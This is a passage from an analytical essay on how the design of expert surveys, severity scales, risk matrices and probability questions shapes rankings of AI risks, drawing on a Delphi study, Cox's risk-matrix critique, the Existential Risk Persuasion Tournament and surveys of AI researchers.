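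They also disagreed about what the item meant. One member distinguished the danger that people will mistreat AI systems that have welfare from the danger that people will make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe AI systems have it. Someone who dismissed the first danger could still score the item high because of the second. Another member thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but said that if AI systems could suffer, their total suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. The scale could not show this, because every outcome above the catastrophe threshold counts as a 5.

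The questions about who was vulnerable had the same problem. All seven types of actor were human institutions or roles, so members couldn't name AI systems as the victims. When they rated responsibility, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main severity and vulnerability figures, put the data in the supplement and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. That was better than publishing a rank that readers would take at face value. But headline statements about "all 24 risks" still include AI welfare, so readers could assume that its probabilities are as meaningful as those of the other risks. The study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason, as its authors acknowledge.

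Splitting the item into two questions would have helped. One could have covered harm to AI systems, with its own severity levels, and the other harm to people from mistaken beliefs about AI sentience. The organisers would still have had to decide how much suffering in an AI system is as bad as a million human deaths, and the panel may not have agreed on an answer.

### Remedies and what they cost

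One remedy is to make the items equally broad, but breadth has no natural unit. Items could cover equal numbers of scenarios or equal amounts of expected harm, though the organisers would already need to know the ranking to equalise expected harm. They can at least look for items, such as the weapons item, that combine dangers with different culprits and different solutions.

Splitting such items adds work for the Delphi panel. Members could give up to 38 numbers for each risk in their expertise: ten for severity across the two scenarios, 14 for the vulnerability and responsibility of seven actors, and 14 for the vulnerability of industry sectors. The average member claimed expertise in 8.4 risks and so could give about 320 numbers. Splitting weapons into three risks would have added up to 76 more for each of the 84 members with expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues rejected a finer list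 because they thought three rounds of it would be too much to ask.

Nested lists reduce the load on members, who judge broad headings first and then divide each heading into parts. The fault-tree result gives this approach some support, since adding detail had little effect on people's estimates. But the choice of headings then matters more. A member with no opinion who splits 100 points evenly across a flat list of 24 risks gives each one 4.2. If the same member splits the points evenly among the repository's seven domains, and then within each domain, each of the two misinformation risks gets 7.1 and each of the six AI safety risks gets 2.4. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found a similar effect when people divided money among beneficiaries, so a funder who sets budgets by heading should expect it too.

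Organisers can also ask members to name their main concerns before showing them any list. This is the best way to find out what the list leaves out or lumps together. One Delphi panel member named AI-enabled cyberweapons, chemical and biological misuse, and the neglect of AI welfare as their top concerns. The study's list combines the first two in a single item. But members answering an open question write down what comes to mind easily, and the researchers have to sort the answers into categories, so the researchers decide what to split or merge. Asking an open question also requires an extra round or a separate group of people. Some exercises let participants add items as they go, which catches omissions but gives the later items less exposure.

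Repeating the analysis with items merged takes no extra work from the panel, so organisers have little reason to skip it. An analyst can merge cyberattacks and bioweapons after the survey but can't separate answers that members gave to a combined item. Organisers therefore have a reason to collect picks on a finer list than the one they plan to publish, since ticking an item takes far less effort than giving 38 ratings. They should choose the mergers before they see the results, because a list of 24 risks has 276 possible pairs and they could otherwise keep trying mergers until their preferred risk came first.

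Better questions alone are unlikely to remove partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the effect even when people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that anchoring persisted despite careful questionnaire design, and they suggest correcting the answers afterwards with a statistical model. The corrected figures depend on the model, and group members may not recognise them as their own.

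The most direct test is to give two random halves of a panel different lists, as Fischhoff and colleagues did with their fault trees. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the lists. But splitting the panel makes the results less precise. With 136 people in each half and about a quarter of them picking a given risk, the halves would have to differ by around ten percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

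## Rating scales and risk matrices

A list of AI risks can run from scams that cost one person a few hundred dollars to the collapse of the world economy. Organisers often ask members to rate all of them on about five levels of severity, so each level covers an enormous range. Analysts then number the levels and average or multiply the numbers, which can rank one risk above another whose expected damage is hundreds of times greater.

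### What five levels do to very different harms

Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale from earlier work and described each level separately for ten types of harm. The table shows three of these types.

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | under $10,000 | minor injuries at most | contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | serious injuries, no deaths | breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
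| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | breach affecting over 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy in a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | over 1 million deaths | total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

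A $10 trillion economic collapse costs a million times as much as a $10 million software failure, but a rating scale can give it a score less than twice as high. This happens if a member rates the failure as substantial and the collapse as catastrophic, and the analyst then converts those levels to 3 and 5. The scale also doesn't distinguish the collapse from a $100 billion loss, because both belong to the top level.

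The levels start at $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $100 billion, so each level's minimum loss is 100 times the one below it, or 1,000 times for the top level. Each step up adds one point to a rating, so mean severity in effect averages the losses' orders of magnitude rather than their dollar amounts.

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought this too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the task harder for little extra precision. A rater who expects a $50 billion loss therefore has to round down to severe or up to catastrophic. If 10 out of 100 raters are sure of such a loss, their rounding alone can move the panel's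 estimated chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

The severity question, which MIT FutureTech quotes on the study's website, covers five years but doesn't specify whether to add up losses across years. One member wrote that it would be hard to keep the damage from discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year with cost-effective measures. One year of that damage falls into the gap, but five years add up to $100 billion, which is enough to rate as catastrophic.

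Comparing different kinds of harm is even harder. The catastrophic level pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a life if the two are meant to be equally bad. On the same assumption, the severe level implies $1 million a life at the bottom, where it pairs about 100 deaths with $100 million, and $10,000 a life at the top, where it pairs 1 million deaths with $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues don't claim that the anchors are equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale puts on the same level as 1 million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

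These mismatches affect the scores because members had to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion but kills nobody is catastrophic, while an attack that kills 900,000 people and costs $5 billion is only severe. The rule also ignores how many types of harm a risk causes, so a risk that is severe in all ten columns scores the same as one that is severe in only one. Without a rule like this, each member would have had to weigh deaths against privacy and democracy in their own way. But the rule favours risks that cause a type of harm whose top level is easy to reach.

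### An order that reverses in dollars

Suppose a panel spreads its probability over the five levels for two risks as follows. Suppose also that a substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion. The two lowest levels add almost nothing to the expected losses.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
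| Risk A | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | about $0.5 billion |
| Risk B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 3.1 | about $300 billion |

Risk A has the higher mean severity, but risk B has nearly 600 times the expected loss. This reversal doesn't depend on the exact dollar figures. If every catastrophe cost only $100 billion, B's expected loss would still be at least $30 billion, while A's could not exceed about $5 billion even if every loss were at the top of its level. Changing the numbers assigned to the severity levels can remove the reversal, however. If the catastrophic level counted as 7 instead of 5, B would also have the higher mean, 3.7 to 3.5.

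Expected loss has a weakness too, because the top severity level dominates it. Suppose 100 members rate risk A, and one of them moves 30 percentage points of probability from severe to catastrophic. The panel's estimated chance of catastrophe rises to only 0.3%, but this adds $3 billion to the expected loss and makes it about seven times as large. Mean severity would rise by just 0.003. Someone who distrusts the panel's estimates of extreme events therefore has a reason to prefer mean severity, although it gives the worst outcomes little weight.

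The calculation also assumes that all catastrophes are the same size. A 20% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $20 billion, while a 5% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $500 billion. The scale records both losses as catastrophic, so ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe would put the smaller expected loss first.

### Why risk matrices misplace risks

A risk matrix adds a second coarse scale. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell has a priority, often shown in green, yellow or red. Governments and companies use matrices widely, and the UK's public register of national risks includes one.

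The risk analyst Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

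These errors come from the shape of the grid. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same expected harm lie on a curve, because likelihood has to fall as severity rises to keep their product the same. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and some cells will always contain risks from both sides of it.

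Cox set three conditions for a colouring that at least separates the highest risks from the lowest. Every red risk should have a higher expected harm than every green one, a small change in a risk should not move it directly from green to red, and risks with equal expected harm should share a colour as far as possible. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with equal bands meets these conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow.

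Even this matrix can rate the risk with the lower expected harm as more serious. With both scales running from 0 to 1, a risk with likelihood 0.95 and severity 0.30 is green, although its expected harm is 0.285. A risk with 0.35 on both scales is yellow, with an expected harm of 0.12. The equal bands also suit AI risks badly. If the severity scale ran from no deaths to the death of everyone alive, any disaster that killed fewer than about 2.7 billion people would be green, however likely it was.

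### When a coin would do better

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the likelier risks tend to be less severe. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a publishing and software company, Cox says this may be common in practice. AI risks seem to fit this pattern, since fraud is frequent and a permanent loss of control has never happened.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe Cox's example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* In a two-by-two matrix, a risk is rated low if both its likelihood and its severity are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose the border between low and high is 0.5 on both scales, and likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75.

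| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | medium |
| Moderate on both | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| Rare and serious | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |

When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The moderate risks therefore have the largest expected harm, and these are the ones the matrix rates as low. Every low risk in this example has an expected harm of at least 0.125, and every medium risk has less, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two categories wrong. If the risks are spread evenly along the line and a coin toss settles ties within each category, the matrix ranks a pair of risks correctly about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss alone.

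Negative correlation alone doesn't cause this, though. If likelihood and severity added up to 1.25, the moderate risks would exceed 0.5 on both scales, the matrix would rate them high, and it would get every comparison between categories right. Lowering the border from 0.5 to 0.3 would also fix the original example. But organisers use a matrix because they don't know roughly where the risks lie, and they need to know that to place the borders well.

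Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that Canadian patients could have caught from donated blood. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The lowest category contained risks that differed a thousandfold, which confirms Cox's point about range compression. Even so, the matrix put the observed low and medium risks in the right order. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented infections that fitted the general pattern. They concluded that people should keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than dictate them. Cox's theorem shows that such errors are possible, but this case suggests that they may be less common than the theorem leads one to fear. The case is a mild test, though, because decades of work on blood safety had already removed the larger risks.

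### Arbitrary scores

Many organisations number the rows and columns of a risk matrix and combine the two numbers into a score. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended matrices. Five gave the lowest number to the worst outcome, and the other 25 gave it the highest. The two conventions can lead to different rankings, although either seems fine.

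Suppose the scales run from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst. Data leaks score 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and faulty medical advice scores 3 for both. Multiplying gives 8 for the leaks and 9 for the advice, so the advice comes first. If the numbering is reversed so that 1 is the worst, the leaks score 2 × 4 = 8 and the advice still scores 3 × 3 = 9. But a lower score now means a greater risk, so the leaks come first.

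Adding the two numbers avoids this problem, since the risks tie at 6 under both conventions. Adding also makes sense when each step on either scale multiplies the real quantity by the same factor, because the scores then act as exponents, and adding exponents multiplies the quantities. With linear bands, neither rule has much justification. The security consultant Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, says that adding and multiplying would give the same functional results, but this isn't generally true. A risk scored 5 and 1 ranks above a risk scored 2 and 3 by addition, 6 to 5, but below it by multiplication, 5 to 6.

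The choice of weights can also change which risk ranks higher. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) describes a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6, and finds no explanation for those weights. A highly likely catastrophe scores 4.0 and an almost certain "serious" loss scores 3.8. Swapping the weights would leave the catastrophe at 4.0 and raise the serious loss to 4.2.

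Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found that small changes to where the bands begin and end could change the ranking a lot. One matrix they discuss counts any loss above $20 million as catastrophic, so it would rate a loss just over that amount the same as an oil spill that cost $50 billion. An open-ended likelihood band also groups very different risks together. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, both in the most frequent band of a US military matrix. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix ranks the second higher because each spill is larger, yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. A panel could make the same mistake with AI scams if its top band runs from weekly to thousands of times a day.

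### How people use scales

Smith (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found that likelihood ratings in industrial matrices clustered towards the centre of the scale, while severity ratings were systematically too high. Both biases favour rare disasters over common harms. Suppose a rare disaster deserves 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and a common fraud deserves 5 and 2. Multiplying the two ratings puts the fraud first, 10 to 5. If members avoid the ends of the likelihood scale and rate the likelihoods 2 and 4 instead, the disaster comes first, 10 to 8.

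Some members avoid the ends of a scale, while others use them freely. Survey researchers call such habits response styles, and they seem to vary between countries as well as between people. If every member rates every risk, someone who always answers one level higher than the rest raises all the averages equally and does not change the order of the risks. The order can change when different people rate different risks, as in the Delphi study.

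Two risks can get different average ratings even if everyone holds the same view of both. Suppose half the panel expresses that view as a 5 and the other half as a 4. If people who answer 5 make up 80% of the raters for one risk and 20% for the other, the averages are 4.8 and 4.2, and the whole gap comes from how people use the scale. Concrete anchors such as dollar amounts should reduce this effect by leaving less room for personal interpretation. Analysts can also subtract each member's own average from that member's ratings, but this removes real differences in how dangerous members think AI is, and it works poorly unless members rate many of the same risks.

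Words for probabilities leave more room for interpretation than dollar amounts do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives terms such as "very likely" fixed numerical meanings. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understood these terms. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%, but most participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. Interpretations may also differ between countries. In a comparison of British and Chinese readers, the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the official meanings and varied more.

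Such differences are large enough to change a ranking. Suppose a panel calls a $1 trillion disaster "unlikely" and a $100 billion disaster "likely". The larger disaster has an expected loss of $50 billion if a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 5%, and $300 billion if the reader takes it to mean 30%. If "likely" means somewhere between 60% and 90%, the smaller disaster has an expected loss of between $60 billion and $90 billion. Two readers who both accept the panel's ratings could therefore disagree about which disaster comes first.

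Fordham Now reports that printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC always do this and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)" where the default is 60% to 85%. For AI panels, the numbers matter most when probabilities are low. Wall reports research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero, and many of the worst AI risks may be in that range. Asking members for numbers directly avoids differing interpretations of words, though numerical estimates have their own biases.

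### The case for coarse scales

Talbot doesn't dispute Cox's list of faults but thinks Cox expects too much of a matrix. Matrices are quick to use in a workshop, keep the conversation on track and show people where they disagree. They sort risks into those that need attention now and those that can wait. Talbot argues that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth. A coarse scale also avoids false precision. Someone who can't tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance may still be able to say that a risk is unlikely and severe.

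Talbot attaches conditions to this defence. Each risk needs a precise description that covers the source, the event, what would be harmed and the consequence. "Compromise of sensitive information" is too vague, since it could mean foreign espionage or an employee emailing the wrong person. The levels need clear definitions, and people should compare the costs and benefits of possible measures separately from the risk rating. In one of Talbot's examples, the risk that someone slips on water from a leaking pipe gets a low rating even after the assessors check past incidents, but calling a plumber is so cheap that the organisation should do it anyway.

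There is less evidence that matrices help people understand risks. For *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues gave 1,426 people in the UK information about hypothetical floods, either as a short text or in one of three kinds of matrix. On average, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly and those who read the text answered 7.2, but chance could explain the difference. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

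Coarse scales are easiest to defend when an organisation wants a rough sort, the scale is wide enough to cover the differences between the risks, and someone will look more closely at the top group. A company choosing which of its chatbot's faults to fix this month may well meet these conditions. A panel ranking global AI risks usually doesn't, because the worst outcomes it considers have no upper limit, the most likely harms are often the mildest, and readers tend to treat the published order as the final result. Averaging also removes the protection that coarse scales give against false precision. A panel member who chooses "severe" makes a suitably rough judgement, but publishing a mean of 3.49 encourages readers to compare it with 3.44.

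### Better scales and what they cost

The simplest improvement is to make the numbers on the scale reflect the size of the steps. In a second experiment with 1,273 people, Sutherland and colleagues told everyone that each level was five times the one before. Some participants saw levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second group answered 10.4 of the 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.6 for the first, and still did better when the questions they could answer by reading the labels were excluded. But they got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong, and were slightly worse than the first group at reading a risk's level.

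Logarithmic levels, where each is a fixed multiple of the last, suit harms that differ a millionfold. The Delphi study's money levels are already close to this. Extending the severe level up to $100 billion would close the gap and make every step a factor of 100 or 1,000. But if analysts average labels that grow as fast as the losses, the top level dominates the average, as it does with dollars. The panel still has to choose between mean severity and expected loss, though better labels make that choice visible.

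Adding levels at the top of the scale, for a total of three catastrophic levels beginning at $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, would separate a bad recession from the collapse of the world economy. Krisper also suggests adding a more extreme level to counter people's reluctance to use the end of a scale. But extra categories attract extra probability, so adding levels increases partition dependence. In the earlier example, a member who saw no chance of catastrophe still answered 5%, and would answer about 11% with three catastrophic levels out of seven.

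Asking in two stages should limit this effect. Members would rate the five levels as before, then divide whatever they gave to the catastrophic level among the three sizes. The average member of the Delphi panel, who could rate 8.4 risks in two scenarios, would have to give about 50 more numbers. Organisers could save effort by asking the second question only about risks with a substantial chance of catastrophe.

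Full distributions keep the most information. Krisper recommends estimating ranges of real quantities, running simulations with them and plotting the chance that losses will exceed each amount. In Wall's example, geologists, engineers and insurers model earthquake damage over 20 years, and the decision maker then judges how bad each cost in the whole range would be. The same forecast counts as a significant risk for someone who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss, but not for someone who draws the line at 28. This approach separates the estimate from the values much better than a single score does. But nobody has records of misaligned AI comparable to geologists' long records of earthquakes, and a simulation built on guesses could look far more reliable than it is.

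The Delphi panel's 100-point answers are a good compromise because they already form a distribution over the levels. For each level, analysts can add up the probability that a risk reaches at least that level, as here for risks A and B, to find which comparisons depend on the numbers assigned to the levels.

| | At least minor | At least substantial | At least severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
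| Risk A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Risk B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

If one risk had the higher figure in every column, it would have the higher mean under any scoring that gave worse levels higher numbers. Risk A leads in three columns and risk B in the fourth, so their order depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe harm. An analyst could check all 276 pairs in the Delphi study's public data and publish an order only for those in which one risk leads in every column. This would leave many pairs unordered, and a group that needs a complete ranking would first have to agree on how much worse each level is than the one below it.

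## Asking for probabilities: wording, anchors and time horizons

A panel that answers in numbers avoids the confusion over words like "likely", but the numbers depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. In one test with the general public, a change to the question cut the median estimated probability of human extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Changing the time horizon or the number of deaths in the question can reverse the order of two risks.

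### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

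Later work mostly supports this result for factual estimates. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, with over 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found large effects on all four. The evidence is weaker for prices. Also in 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment on how much money people want to listen to unpleasant noises. They found a much smaller effect, which chance could explain.

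Estimates of extinction risk seem especially open to anchoring, because people have few facts with which to correct a bad starting point. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) may be an example. Its background notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' initial median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of the organisers. The experts may have anchored on the listed estimates, or they may have found the same arguments convincing as the people who made them. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, began at 0.5%, so if they read the same notes, the listed estimates didn't influence both groups equally.

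### The XPT and its test on the public

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Participants made private forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that the organisers spent about six months on definitions, including three pages on what counts as an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting the other participants' forecasts. The experts weren't a representative sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common.

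The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, after months of discussion, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups also remained far apart on extinction caused by AI, with medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their medians were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between or close to the experts' and superforecasters' answers for total extinction. The organisers then went back to the same pool of people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1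 in 10 million). This time, respondents filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The XPT report gives the new medians as 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower than the first estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

The organisers changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so their test can't separate the two effects. For extinction from any cause, they tested only two of the four possible combinations of format and examples.

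| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | 5% | not tested |
| Answer as 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Percentages may lead people to consider only whole numbers from 1 to 99. Examples of rare events may anchor people on tiny probabilities or teach them how small a chance can be. Asking the same people again could have suggested that their earlier answers were wrong. Giving each combination of answer format and examples to a different random group would separate these explanations.

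Karger described a further test that suggests anchoring. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely", whatever number was there. People can use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%.

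Experts and superforecasters haven't been asked the new question. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected it to have a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the new question lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% a thousandfold and the AI experts' 3% ten-thousandfold, the answers would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, making the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

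The size of the estimate matters most when a group compares extinction with ordinary hazards. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A hazard expected to kill 10,000 people would rank far below AI extinction if the group used 2%, but above it if the group used 1 in 30 million. Comparisons between extinction risks changed much less with the answer format. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. A panel that asks about every risk in the same way can therefore be more confident in the order of the risks than in their probabilities.

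Neither level is clearly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that very small calculated probabilities deserve distrust, because the chance of a flaw in the underlying argument may be much larger than the probability itself. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 300 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

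### How the time horizon reverses an order

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability of the same events by several dates. In the superforecasters' median estimates, nuclear war was a more likely cause of extinction than AI by 2030, but AI was the more likely cause by 2050 and 2100.

| Superforecasters' median | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
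| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% |

These answers are consistent because nuclear arsenals already exist, while an AI system able to kill everyone would require further progress. If the added risk is spread evenly over each period, the yearly nuclear risk is about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2030, and the yearly AI risk is about 560 times higher. A group planning for the next few years could reasonably put nuclear war first and still agree about the probabilities with a group planning for the century.

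In this reversal, the 2030 ranking is less reliable than the 2100 ranking. It depends on the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and people have trouble with probabilities that small. The superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI also differed by larger ratios for extinction by 2030 than by 2100.

A different weakness of long horizons is that forecasters won't face the results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback is lower. But the same pattern would appear if the worried forecasters expected dangerous AI to arrive in a few decades.

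Groups that appear to disagree can give closer estimates when the horizon is very long. In a later project by the institute, people concerned about AI risk gave a 40% chance, and sceptics 30%, that AI would cause one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years. The two groups had disagreed strongly about 2100. The 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, such as the loss of half the population combined with a large drop in wellbeing, so the horizon may not explain all of the agreement.

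The horizon also matters for less extreme risks, as the World Economic Forum's two rankings showed. Organisers can ask about at least two dates and publish a ranking for each. If they can ask about only one, it should match the period their decision will affect.

### How surveys of AI researchers vary the question

Surveys about future AI can fix the probability and ask for a year, or fix the year and ask for a probability. Müller and Bostrom (2016) fixed the probability in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a one in two chance by 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. AI researchers who are given fixed years tend to make later forecasts than those given fixed probabilities, although someone with a complete and settled view would give matching answers to both kinds of question.

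Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and randomly varied several questions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the forecast for all tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey, so a year of AI progress moved the date by 13 years, about a fifth as far as the change of wording did.

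The researchers also answered different questions about extinction. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another gave a median probability of 10% that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Describing a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine, as separate branches did in the fault-tree experiments. If a ranking used the general wording for one risk and the specific wording for another, that difference alone could reverse their order.

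Some researchers object to being asked for a probability of extinction at all. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the main professional association for AI, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He was among about 20,000 people invited to the 2023 survey and declined after reading the questions. If sceptics are more likely to decline, the wording also affects who answers, and randomly varying it among respondents can't detect this. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias, but comparing groups of researchers by background would miss differences in attitude within each group.

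An open question about worries gives a different impression of AI researchers than a request for probabilities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risks. This is consistent with the 5% median from 2023, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. But journalists could use the two results to support opposite claims about whether researchers fear extinction.

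The 2023 medians are now three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That suggests widespread concern, but it can't update the 5%. Someone could support a slowdown whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, or could support it because of job losses.

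### Seven answer boxes at a Harvard talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the general extinction question for people attending a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. At the talk, Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case that advanced AI threatens everyone's life. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median answer in the 40–60% range and a mean of about 50%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

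Kestin and Soares list several possible causes for the gap. Their respondents came from a different population and had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys. The question was also different. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and had them choose from seven ranges, whereas the researchers had typed in a number.

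The added assumption could make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that governments will intervene, and puts the extinction risk at 5% if they do and 40% if they don't. Their overall probability is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%, but they should answer 40% to the Harvard question.

The boxes ran from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with 40–60% in the middle. Random ticking would have put 57% of answers at 40% or higher, with a mean of 50%. The actual figures before the talk were 57% and 50.5%. The audience wasn't answering at random, because 61% chose the same box again about an hour later, and chance would produce only about 14%. But people who are unsure may choose boxes near the middle of a list, which would also give averages near 50%.

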